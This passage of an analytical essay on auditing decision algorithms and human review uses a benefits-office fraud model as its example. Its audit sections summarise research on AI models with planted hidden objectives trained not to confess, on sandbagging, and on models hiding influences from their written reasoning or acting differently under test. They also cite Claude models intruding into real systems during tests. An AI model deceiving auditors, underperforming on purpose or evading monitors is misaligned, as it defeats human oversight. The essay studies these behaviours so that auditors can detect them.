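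| Model internals | No | No | Yes for a short rule, in part for a large network | Helps find inputs that cause failures |
| The organisation's records | Sometimes, from appeals and complaints | Errors the organisation already knows about | What the rule was supposed to be | Planned changes and unpublished tests |

The first two questions depend on facts about the claimants that the model does not contain. An auditor could have access to every weight in the fraud model and still not know whether a particular claimant lied.

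### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of the year's 10,000 claims at random, investigates each one properly, and finds that the system handled all 300 correctly. If the system's true error rate is p, the probability of a sample with no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1% this is 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 errors in the year's claims.

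A sample of 300 cases will probably miss rare failures. If the system fails once in 10,000 cases, the chance that the sample includes a failure is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need about 30,000 cases, which is three years of claims.

The sample also can't show whether the remaining errors are spread out or all fall on one group. Suppose 100 of the claimants are grandparents raising grandchildren, and the system wrongly flags every one of them. A random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of them. An auditor who suspects such a problem should check all 100 directly, which takes a third as much work as checking the sample.

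A random sample also contains few of the cases that matter most to claimants. The system flags 5% of claims, so a sample of 300 will include about 15 flagged claims. Even if all 15 deserved an inquiry, up to 90 of the year's 500 inquiries (18%) could be undeserved. An auditor who cares mainly about wrongful inquiries should sample the flagged claims separately.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error, which the earlier findings on labels make doubtful. If the auditor notices only 80% of errors, a clean sample puts the rate below about 1.25% instead of 1%. The figures also assume that future claims resemble the sample, so they give no information about the telephone claims that start next spring, or about any claims once the supplier has updated the model.

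### The claims nobody investigated

To draw a random sample, the office has to investigate people it has no reason to suspect, which it may well prefer not to do. If it investigates only the claims the system flags, it learns the truth only about those. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example was American bail decisions, where a court can learn whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases them.

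A random check of the claims the system didn't flag can fill the gap only roughly. Suppose investigators find fraud in 300 of the 500 flagged claims and in four of 200 unflagged claims picked at random. The best estimate is then that 2% of the 9,500 unflagged claims, or 190, are fraudulent, and that the system catches about 61% of fraud. But with only four cases, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the 2% runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the system could be catching anywhere from 39% to 85% of fraud.

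The gap can widen if the office retrains the model on its own findings. A type of fraud that the first model misses gets no "fraud" labels, so the second model has no examples of it to learn from. Each new model can look better than the last on the office's figures, because those figures cover only the types of fraud the office already finds.

Lakkaraju's team found a partial way round this for bail. Some judges release more defendants than others, and the court knows what happened to everyone released. The researchers take the people released by the most lenient judges and have the model detain the riskiest of them until it has detained as many people as a stricter judge would. They then compare the crimes committed by the remaining people with those committed by people the stricter judge released. The method requires that the judges handle similar cases, and it cannot assess the model's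 decisions about defendants whom no judge would release. The benefits office could use the same method if its investigators differed in how readily they opened files. If they all open only the files the system flags, the office has no such difference to use and must again investigate at random, though it can keep paying people while it does so.

### What logs leave out

Auditors most often have access to logs, which companies may overrate. Solozobov distinguishes replaying a decision, which requires the inputs and the exact version of the model, from evaluating it, which also requires knowing whether the right information was available and whether the model was fit for the purpose. In his example, a payment scores 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for review, so it goes through and later proves fraudulent. The log may correctly record the score and the threshold but not why anyone thought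 0.75 was suitable for that type of payment.

A log can also be incomplete in ways an auditor can't detect from the log itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for an outside evaluator, it found more transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. No method of sampling the original transcripts could have found this incident, because its transcript was not among them.

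Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is a good sign, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first stage also discarded 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any, so the search would have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs.

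### Asking the system directly

An auditor who can query the system freely can test any case without waiting for it to come up. For a small model, this can be enough to determine the rule completely. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible claims, and a computer that tries 1,000 a second gets through them all in under 18 minutes. The auditor then knows the model's output for every claim it could receive, including those of households that have never applied, but not whether those outputs are right.

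This approach quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. If the office adds four features with 100 possible values each, the same computer would need more than 3,000 years to test every combination. If the system is a language model that reads letters from claimants, nobody could list all the possible inputs, so the auditor has to choose which ones to try.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) base their argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* on this difficulty. Black-box access lets an auditor query the model freely. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activity as it processes an input, and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. As far as the public knew at the time, most outside audits of the leading commercial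 models had been black-box.

Black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs, can mislead. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. And if a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, which matters if the company later removes the filter. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out dangerous abilities it doesn't show in ordinary use.

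Because companies worry about leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test on the model's internals without being able to copy the weights. They also quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than "direct access to source code", such as input/output auditing. Google's argument is reasonable for source code specifically, because a learned system's code mostly describes how to train and run it, while the rule it uses to make decisions is in the weights.

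*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, but argues that it also has advantages. An auditor can use the same test on any kind of model and observes the system's actual behaviour, while findings about its internals still need interpretation. This seems right for the fraud model, because a formula gives a copied claim the same score as a real one. A language model, however, may detect signs of a test and answer differently, so its behaviour under audit is weaker evidence of its behaviour in use.

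### Looking for something unknown

The test of online and paper claims works because the office already suspects that the system treats them differently. An auditor often starts without such a suspicion. To measure how well auditors do without one, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed automated raters liked, including putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This supports Casper and colleagues' position, but one team is a small sample, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered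 more. Searching the training data for odd patterns may explain much of the three teams' success, and an office could allow that without revealing the weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a later game, in which one team trained some models to perform worse than they could and another team tried to identify them. Querying the models was not enough, because a model that imitates a weaker one gives the same answers. A little further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

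In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 versions of one language model with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, a small Claude model, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

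| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that has the target write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models that had received tougher training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. These results suggest that deeper access does not always give a better audit.

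Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An investigator who doesn't think of claiming to work at Anthropic won't see the difference. One of the good tools had the model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor would face the same problem with a benefits system that was lenient towards one employer's staff.

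Part of the trouble with internal tools was how the investigator used them. In a model that cheated on programming tasks, the investigator saw internal features related to the format of competition problems, which was a strong clue, but kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. Defenders of internal access can fairly reply that a more capable investigator would have made more of the clue, and the team expects this gap may narrow. In one group of models that were biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 14 with an internal tool and 15 with the best outside tools.

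The benchmark probably makes auditing look easier than it is, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave recognisable traces in a model, which a habit that developed gradually might not. It also leaves out the important risk of false positives. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

Auditing tools can have blind spots. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, who built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation in the model it examined, but caught the other fixation. An office that uses a supplier's model to audit another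 model from the same supplier should therefore be wary.

### Reading the company's own records

A company knows things about its model that no outsider could find by testing it, including which problems it has already seen. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has had unusual access to such knowledge through its reviews, since 2025, of Anthropic's reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with staff. In a March 2026 review, METR doubted that Anthropic's own tests were sensitive enough, partly because a model may notice that it is being tested, and partly because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour.

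Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals the developers didn't intend and don't know about, is very unlikely to pervade its models' behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

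The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm; the company's safeguards and training counted for much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version of the report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

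In Anthropic's defence, the company showed unflattering evidence to a critic who then published the criticism, and nobody could prove that a model has no hidden goals. But the two sides agree for a reason that is temporary. If the risk is low because the models lack ability, someone has to reassess it for every more capable model, using methods the reviewers already distrust.

In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems as its employees do. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In *Independent Assessment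 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. So even an auditor with an employee's access may reach a judgment that other experts could dispute, and readers who can't see the evidence have to trust that judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "auditing" is premature here because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. That objection applies much less to the benefits office, whose auditor can count wrongful inquiries even if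 the office keeps the claimants' files confidential.

### Rules short enough to read

An auditor can also use explanations to learn the rule. An office can use a model simple enough for people to read, or keep a complicated one and add software that explains its decisions afterwards.

Cynthia Rudin argued for the first option in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She pointed out that an added explanation can't agree with the model in every case, because then it would be an equally good model and the office could use it instead. If the explanation agrees with the fraud model on 90% of the 500 flagged claims, about 50 claimants get an account that doesn't match what the model did, and neither they nor the office can tell which ones. This is a serious defect where the law entitles people to an explanation.

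Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- Predict arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

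This rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, the score that American judges use. Anyone can see that it treats young men differently from young women and can object to that. An auditor can work out what it will do with every future defendant without running any software. The auditor still can't learn from the rule whether arrests, the label it predicts, are a fair measure of crime.

Her argument works best for tables of meaningful features, such as the benefits office's. Nobody has found a four-line rule for reading chest X-rays, so an office that uses software to read them has to choose between an imperfect explanation and none. An imperfect explanation can still help an auditor who treats it as a hypothesis to test. If the explanation for a claim's high score is that the employer's confirmation was missing, the auditor can add one, run the claim again and see whether the score falls.

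People who can read a model's rule may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Participants were given the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them. Those who saw a clear model with only two features were better at anticipating its predictions. But people who saw the calculations were worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information.

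This finding is a problem for anyone who expects transparency to help a caseworker who handles one file after another. It is less of a problem for Rudin's position, because the participants were judging individual prices. An auditor with a week to study a four-line rule can look for the kinds of case it handles badly before any of them arises.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text reported what led to the answer, an auditor could rely on reading it.

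Researchers test this by introducing an influence they control and checking whether the text mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

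The best reply is that such hints are too easy, since a model can follow one without having to work anything out in writing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing on tasks hard enough to require written steps. Evaluators evidently think a model's written reasoning is worth reading. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

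In the benefits office, this would make some faults much easier to find in the model's written reasoning than others. To compare a claimant's income across six employers and two years, a model probably has to write out the sums, and a caseworker could find the wrong figure. Treating online claims with more suspicion requires no such working, so the model could do it without mentioning online filing. Running the paper and online copies would remain the better test for that fault.

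An auditor might instead examine the network itself rather than its text, down to single neurons, the units whose activity carries information through the network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if an auditor considers their positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata disputes the view, held by many researchers, that reading single neurons is hopeless because each one seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers separately found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

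If this holds for other models, auditors will have a better list of parts to examine. But a decision may depend on thousands of neurons together, and knowing what each one responds to isn't enough to know the rule. An auditor who found a neuron that responded to online filing would still have to switch it off and run the claims again to learn whether it had caused anyone to lose their payments.

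## Whether a reviewer corrects the system's errors

The office relies on the caseworker who reviews the system's inquiries to notice when the system has made a mistake. That caseworker has one file and perhaps a few minutes, whereas an auditor can spend a week switching off neurons and rerunning claims.

People who recommend this kind of review seldom spell out why it should work. The argument seems to need four premises:

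1. The reviewer sees the facts that matter to the case.
2. The reviewer forms a judgment that is independent of the system's.
3. The reviewer has the time and the authority to disagree.
4. The reviewer disagrees more often when the system is wrong than when it is right.

The conclusion is that fewer mistakes get through with a reviewer than without one.

A trial from November 2026 weakens the argument that human reviewers correct a system's errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then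 60%, then 50%, and for none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about changes.

The physicians corrected some of the AI's errors, since they were right more than half the time on the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong. But half of them also gave an answer before receiving each piece of advice, and those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the bad advice apparently led them to miss diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. On the first ten recordings, supervision did harm, because the physicians scored below the 90% the AI would have scored alone.

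### The break-even point

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many errors they correct and how many correct results they overturn. Suppose someone reviews the system's result on all 10,000 claims in the benefits office, and the system is wrong on 500 of them. The rates here are invented. If the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, 300 remain. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct results, that adds 285 errors. The office ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than the system made alone.

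This reviewer disagrees with the system about 13 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and the office is still worse off. Correct results outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so even rare second-guessing does a lot of damage. If the system's error rate is e and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, review breaks even when the reviewer overturns a share

f = c × e / (1 − e)

of the correct results. For the office, that is about 2.1%. The limit gets tighter as the system gets more accurate:

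| System's error rate | Correct results a reviewer can overturn before review does harm, at a 40% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

An office that buys a better system and keeps the same reviewer may therefore find that review has started to add errors.

The result looks much better if the caseworker sees only the 500 flagged claims. Suppose 200 of those don't deserve an inquiry, and the system's other 300 errors are frauds it failed to flag. At the same rates, the caseworker spares 80 of the 200 claimants and wrongly drops nine of the 300 correctly flagged claims, so total errors fall from 500 to 429. Review helps here because mistakes are common among the flagged claims, though it does nothing about the missed frauds. These totals count every error equally. An office that thinks a wrongly stopped payment is far worse than a missed fraud could reasonably accept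 more errors overall in order to wrongly stop fewer payments.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, and groups of three people working without it were right on 62.5%. The groups were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always preferring the groups' answer would therefore have introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

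Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78.0%, so the people had plenty to contribute, but it was hard to know when to rely on them. The team tested 260 set-ups for choosing between the two answers automatically. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. The team also deliberately chose questions that models found hard, which gave people more chances to correct the AI than they would have with a system that is usually right.

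### What the reviewer gets to see

A caseworker can open the claimant's file and perhaps phone the claimant. People who supervise AI agents often see much less. Programming agents, for example, ask the user for permission before running a command, and the request may show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. A one-line request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains.

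Sometimes a reviewer can see each action but not the actions' combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested requests that were dangerous because of earlier steps. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions when shown a conventional request, 39 when shown a log of the earlier steps, and 29 when shown the same facts arranged around the consequences. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

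Better information helps people catch errors, but in the experiment it also made them slightly warier of harmless actions. They approved 91.7% of these with the conventional request and 85.8% with the most informative one. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in twenty were unsafe and people's error rates stayed the same, the most informative request would lead to about 1,470 wrong answers per 10,000, compared with 1,070 for the conventional one. Nearly all of the 1,470 would be refusals of harmless actions, which may cause only a short delay, so the more informative request could still be worth using. People would probably also behave differently if unsafe requests were rare.

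More information can distract, too, as the model's calculations did in the apartment-price experiments.

### A judgment of one's own

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

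Experience clearly helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. The figures therefore show how strongly advice can influence an expert, rather than how often this happens in a hospital.

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a popular remedy, but it didn't help physicians resist bad advice in the heart-sound trial. Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help, and had half the physicians answer first. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, 52% of this group's final answers were correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The answer-first group's confidence in their own answers had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that these physicians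 doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. With only 24 people in each group, the trial doesn't establish that answering first does harm.

A fluent explanation may make it harder for a reviewer to judge independently. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. The paper reports that seeing the reasoning raised their trust and made them rely less on what they knew and the AI didn't.

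A manager who tracks only overall accuracy could easily miss this loss of independence. When Shi and colleagues gave raters three possible answers from the AI, each with a reason, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 20.6%, on questions that the AI alone got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 points on questions that the AI got right. The comparison is observational, so something other than the assistance may account for part of the difference.

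### Time, authority and attention

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked people with the relevant expertise to check an AI's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The study draws on four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to change it, control over their own actions (which a tired person may lack) and the intention to do the job properly. A benefits office can grant the power in a job description, but a heavy workload can still leave a reviewer without the other three.

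Most of the recent field data on this comes from programmers who work with agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, and the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree when a proposal is worth reading and they know what they wanted. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), fewer than half of software practitioners (47.7%) believed that they read permission requests carefully.

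Anthropic also had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught six that it missed.

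A company published these figures about its own product, in a post announcing that the automatic check would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. The break-even calculation also depends as much on how many harmless commands the testers and the automatic check would each have stopped as on how many errors they caught.

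People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions they were shown, letting through 96 of 238. With catch rates ranging from 5% to 60%, the office can't simply use a published figure in its own calculation.

Many users eventually stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They give up approving actions beforehand (Baum and Laux's "gate") but keep the ability to interrupt (the "switch"). Anthropic regards this as a change of strategy rather than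 neglect. In support of that view, users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction. But people seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build directly on Anthropic's models, 67% of agents' actions on complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

Interrupting at the right moment requires following what the system is doing, which is hard for someone who only watches. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch for failures and take over. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't attend well to a display on which little happens. When a failure occurs, the operator needs more skill than usual but is out of practice because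 the machine normally does the work.

Later experiments supported her. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with the help of a computer program that then failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and made slower decisions after the failure. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The office's fraud model arguably selects an action when it proposes an inquiry instead of just displaying the mismatch in income.

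Hannon and colleagues recall that pilots in the 1980s and 1990s got into trouble when they couldn't understand what their autopilots were doing, and investigators studied the crashes closely. But a diagnostic system that misdiagnoses one patient at a time, at a low rate, may prompt no investigation. The office's wrongful inquiries would also come one at a time, each to a different caseworker.

### Disagreeing in the right cases

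The best evidence that reviewers disagree with the system when they should comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

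The study observed trained workers making real decisions, so it deserves more weight than most laboratory results. But "wrong" here means the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have calculated. The workers noticed the effects of a computing fault, which doesn't show that they could correct a score the tool had calculated as designed, or that the total number of bad decisions fell.

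In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), online workers predicted the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial. Those who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for White ones. Using these reviewers to protect defendants from a biased score would therefore have introduced another source of bias.

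*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger experiment with 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some participants received advice from a discriminatory AI, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

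The difference from Allegheny County may be due to the kind of error. A call worker who has just heard a frightening report can see that a low score doesn't fit it, but a loan officer looking at one rejected woman can't see that the system would have accepted a similar man. If so, the benefits office can expect its caseworkers to catch some of the model's large errors on individual claims, but not a general tendency to flag people who filed online.

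Reviewers also differ in skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research on facial recognition, where a person typically checks a match that an algorithm proposes. People varied widely in their ability to tell faces apart, and the algorithms performed about as well as the higher-scoring people. An employer who gives this job to whoever is available may therefore get a reviewer who is worse than the system at matching faces.

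*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is what the break-even calculation predicts. On average, however, the combination did beat people working without AI. An office that would otherwise have to rely on a caseworker with no model could therefore gain from using both, even if the model alone would make fewer errors.

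It is uncertain how far this applies to offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks.

### A new system, and someone to blame

Legislators often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person in the process. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is consistent but misses context, which people understand, so they expect the two together to have both strengths. But the combination is a new system that can fail in its own ways. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who could classify the recordings fairly well became less accurate once a failing AI advised them. Testing the physicians alone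 or the AI alone would not have revealed this.

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to oversee the whole system, including the equipment, the person's training and the organisation around them, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They also ask lawmakers to state what the person is for. The person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, bear responsibility, or slow the process down. These jobs need different people and different powers. For example, a reviewer who has to correct a fraud score needs the file, the employer's number and time to check the facts, while one who is only there to slow the process down needs neither the file nor the number.

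In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines more than forty such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, he argues, the requirement makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without asking whether it should. He wants agencies to justify using the algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on either.

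A harsher view is that the reviewer's main function is to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this role a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and lost control of the aircraft. The pilots received most of the blame, although the automation had shaped the situation they faced.

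Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A caseworker whose name is on every suspended payment, but whose manager complains whenever the queue grows, is in roughly this position. The call workers in Allegheny County overrode a score even though it was hard to override, which shows that this isn't inevitable.

### What the experiments leave out

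The evidence so far suggests that a reviewer is an expensive and rather unreliable way to catch errors. But much of it comes from tasks in which the person and the machine judge the same recording, picture or question, so it doesn't capture a caseworker's ability to find out things the model was never given. For example, any model given only household size will treat a grandmother who has taken in four children as unusual, while a caseworker can learn the reason with one phone call.

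Discretion is even harder to measure. The automated assessment that recorded no foot problems for an amputee applied its rule correctly, so a study that scored reviewers against the rule would have counted a sensible override as a mistake. The same could happen with the fraud model. If a claimant reported a new job six weeks late because her husband was dying, this may still be fraud under the investigators' definition, and a decent caseworker may decline to open an inquiry. That decision might be counted in the break-even calculation among the 3% of correct results that the reviewer spoiled. This is a serious objection to judging review by error counts alone, although discretion also lets reviewers act on the prejudices that the Joint Research Centre found.

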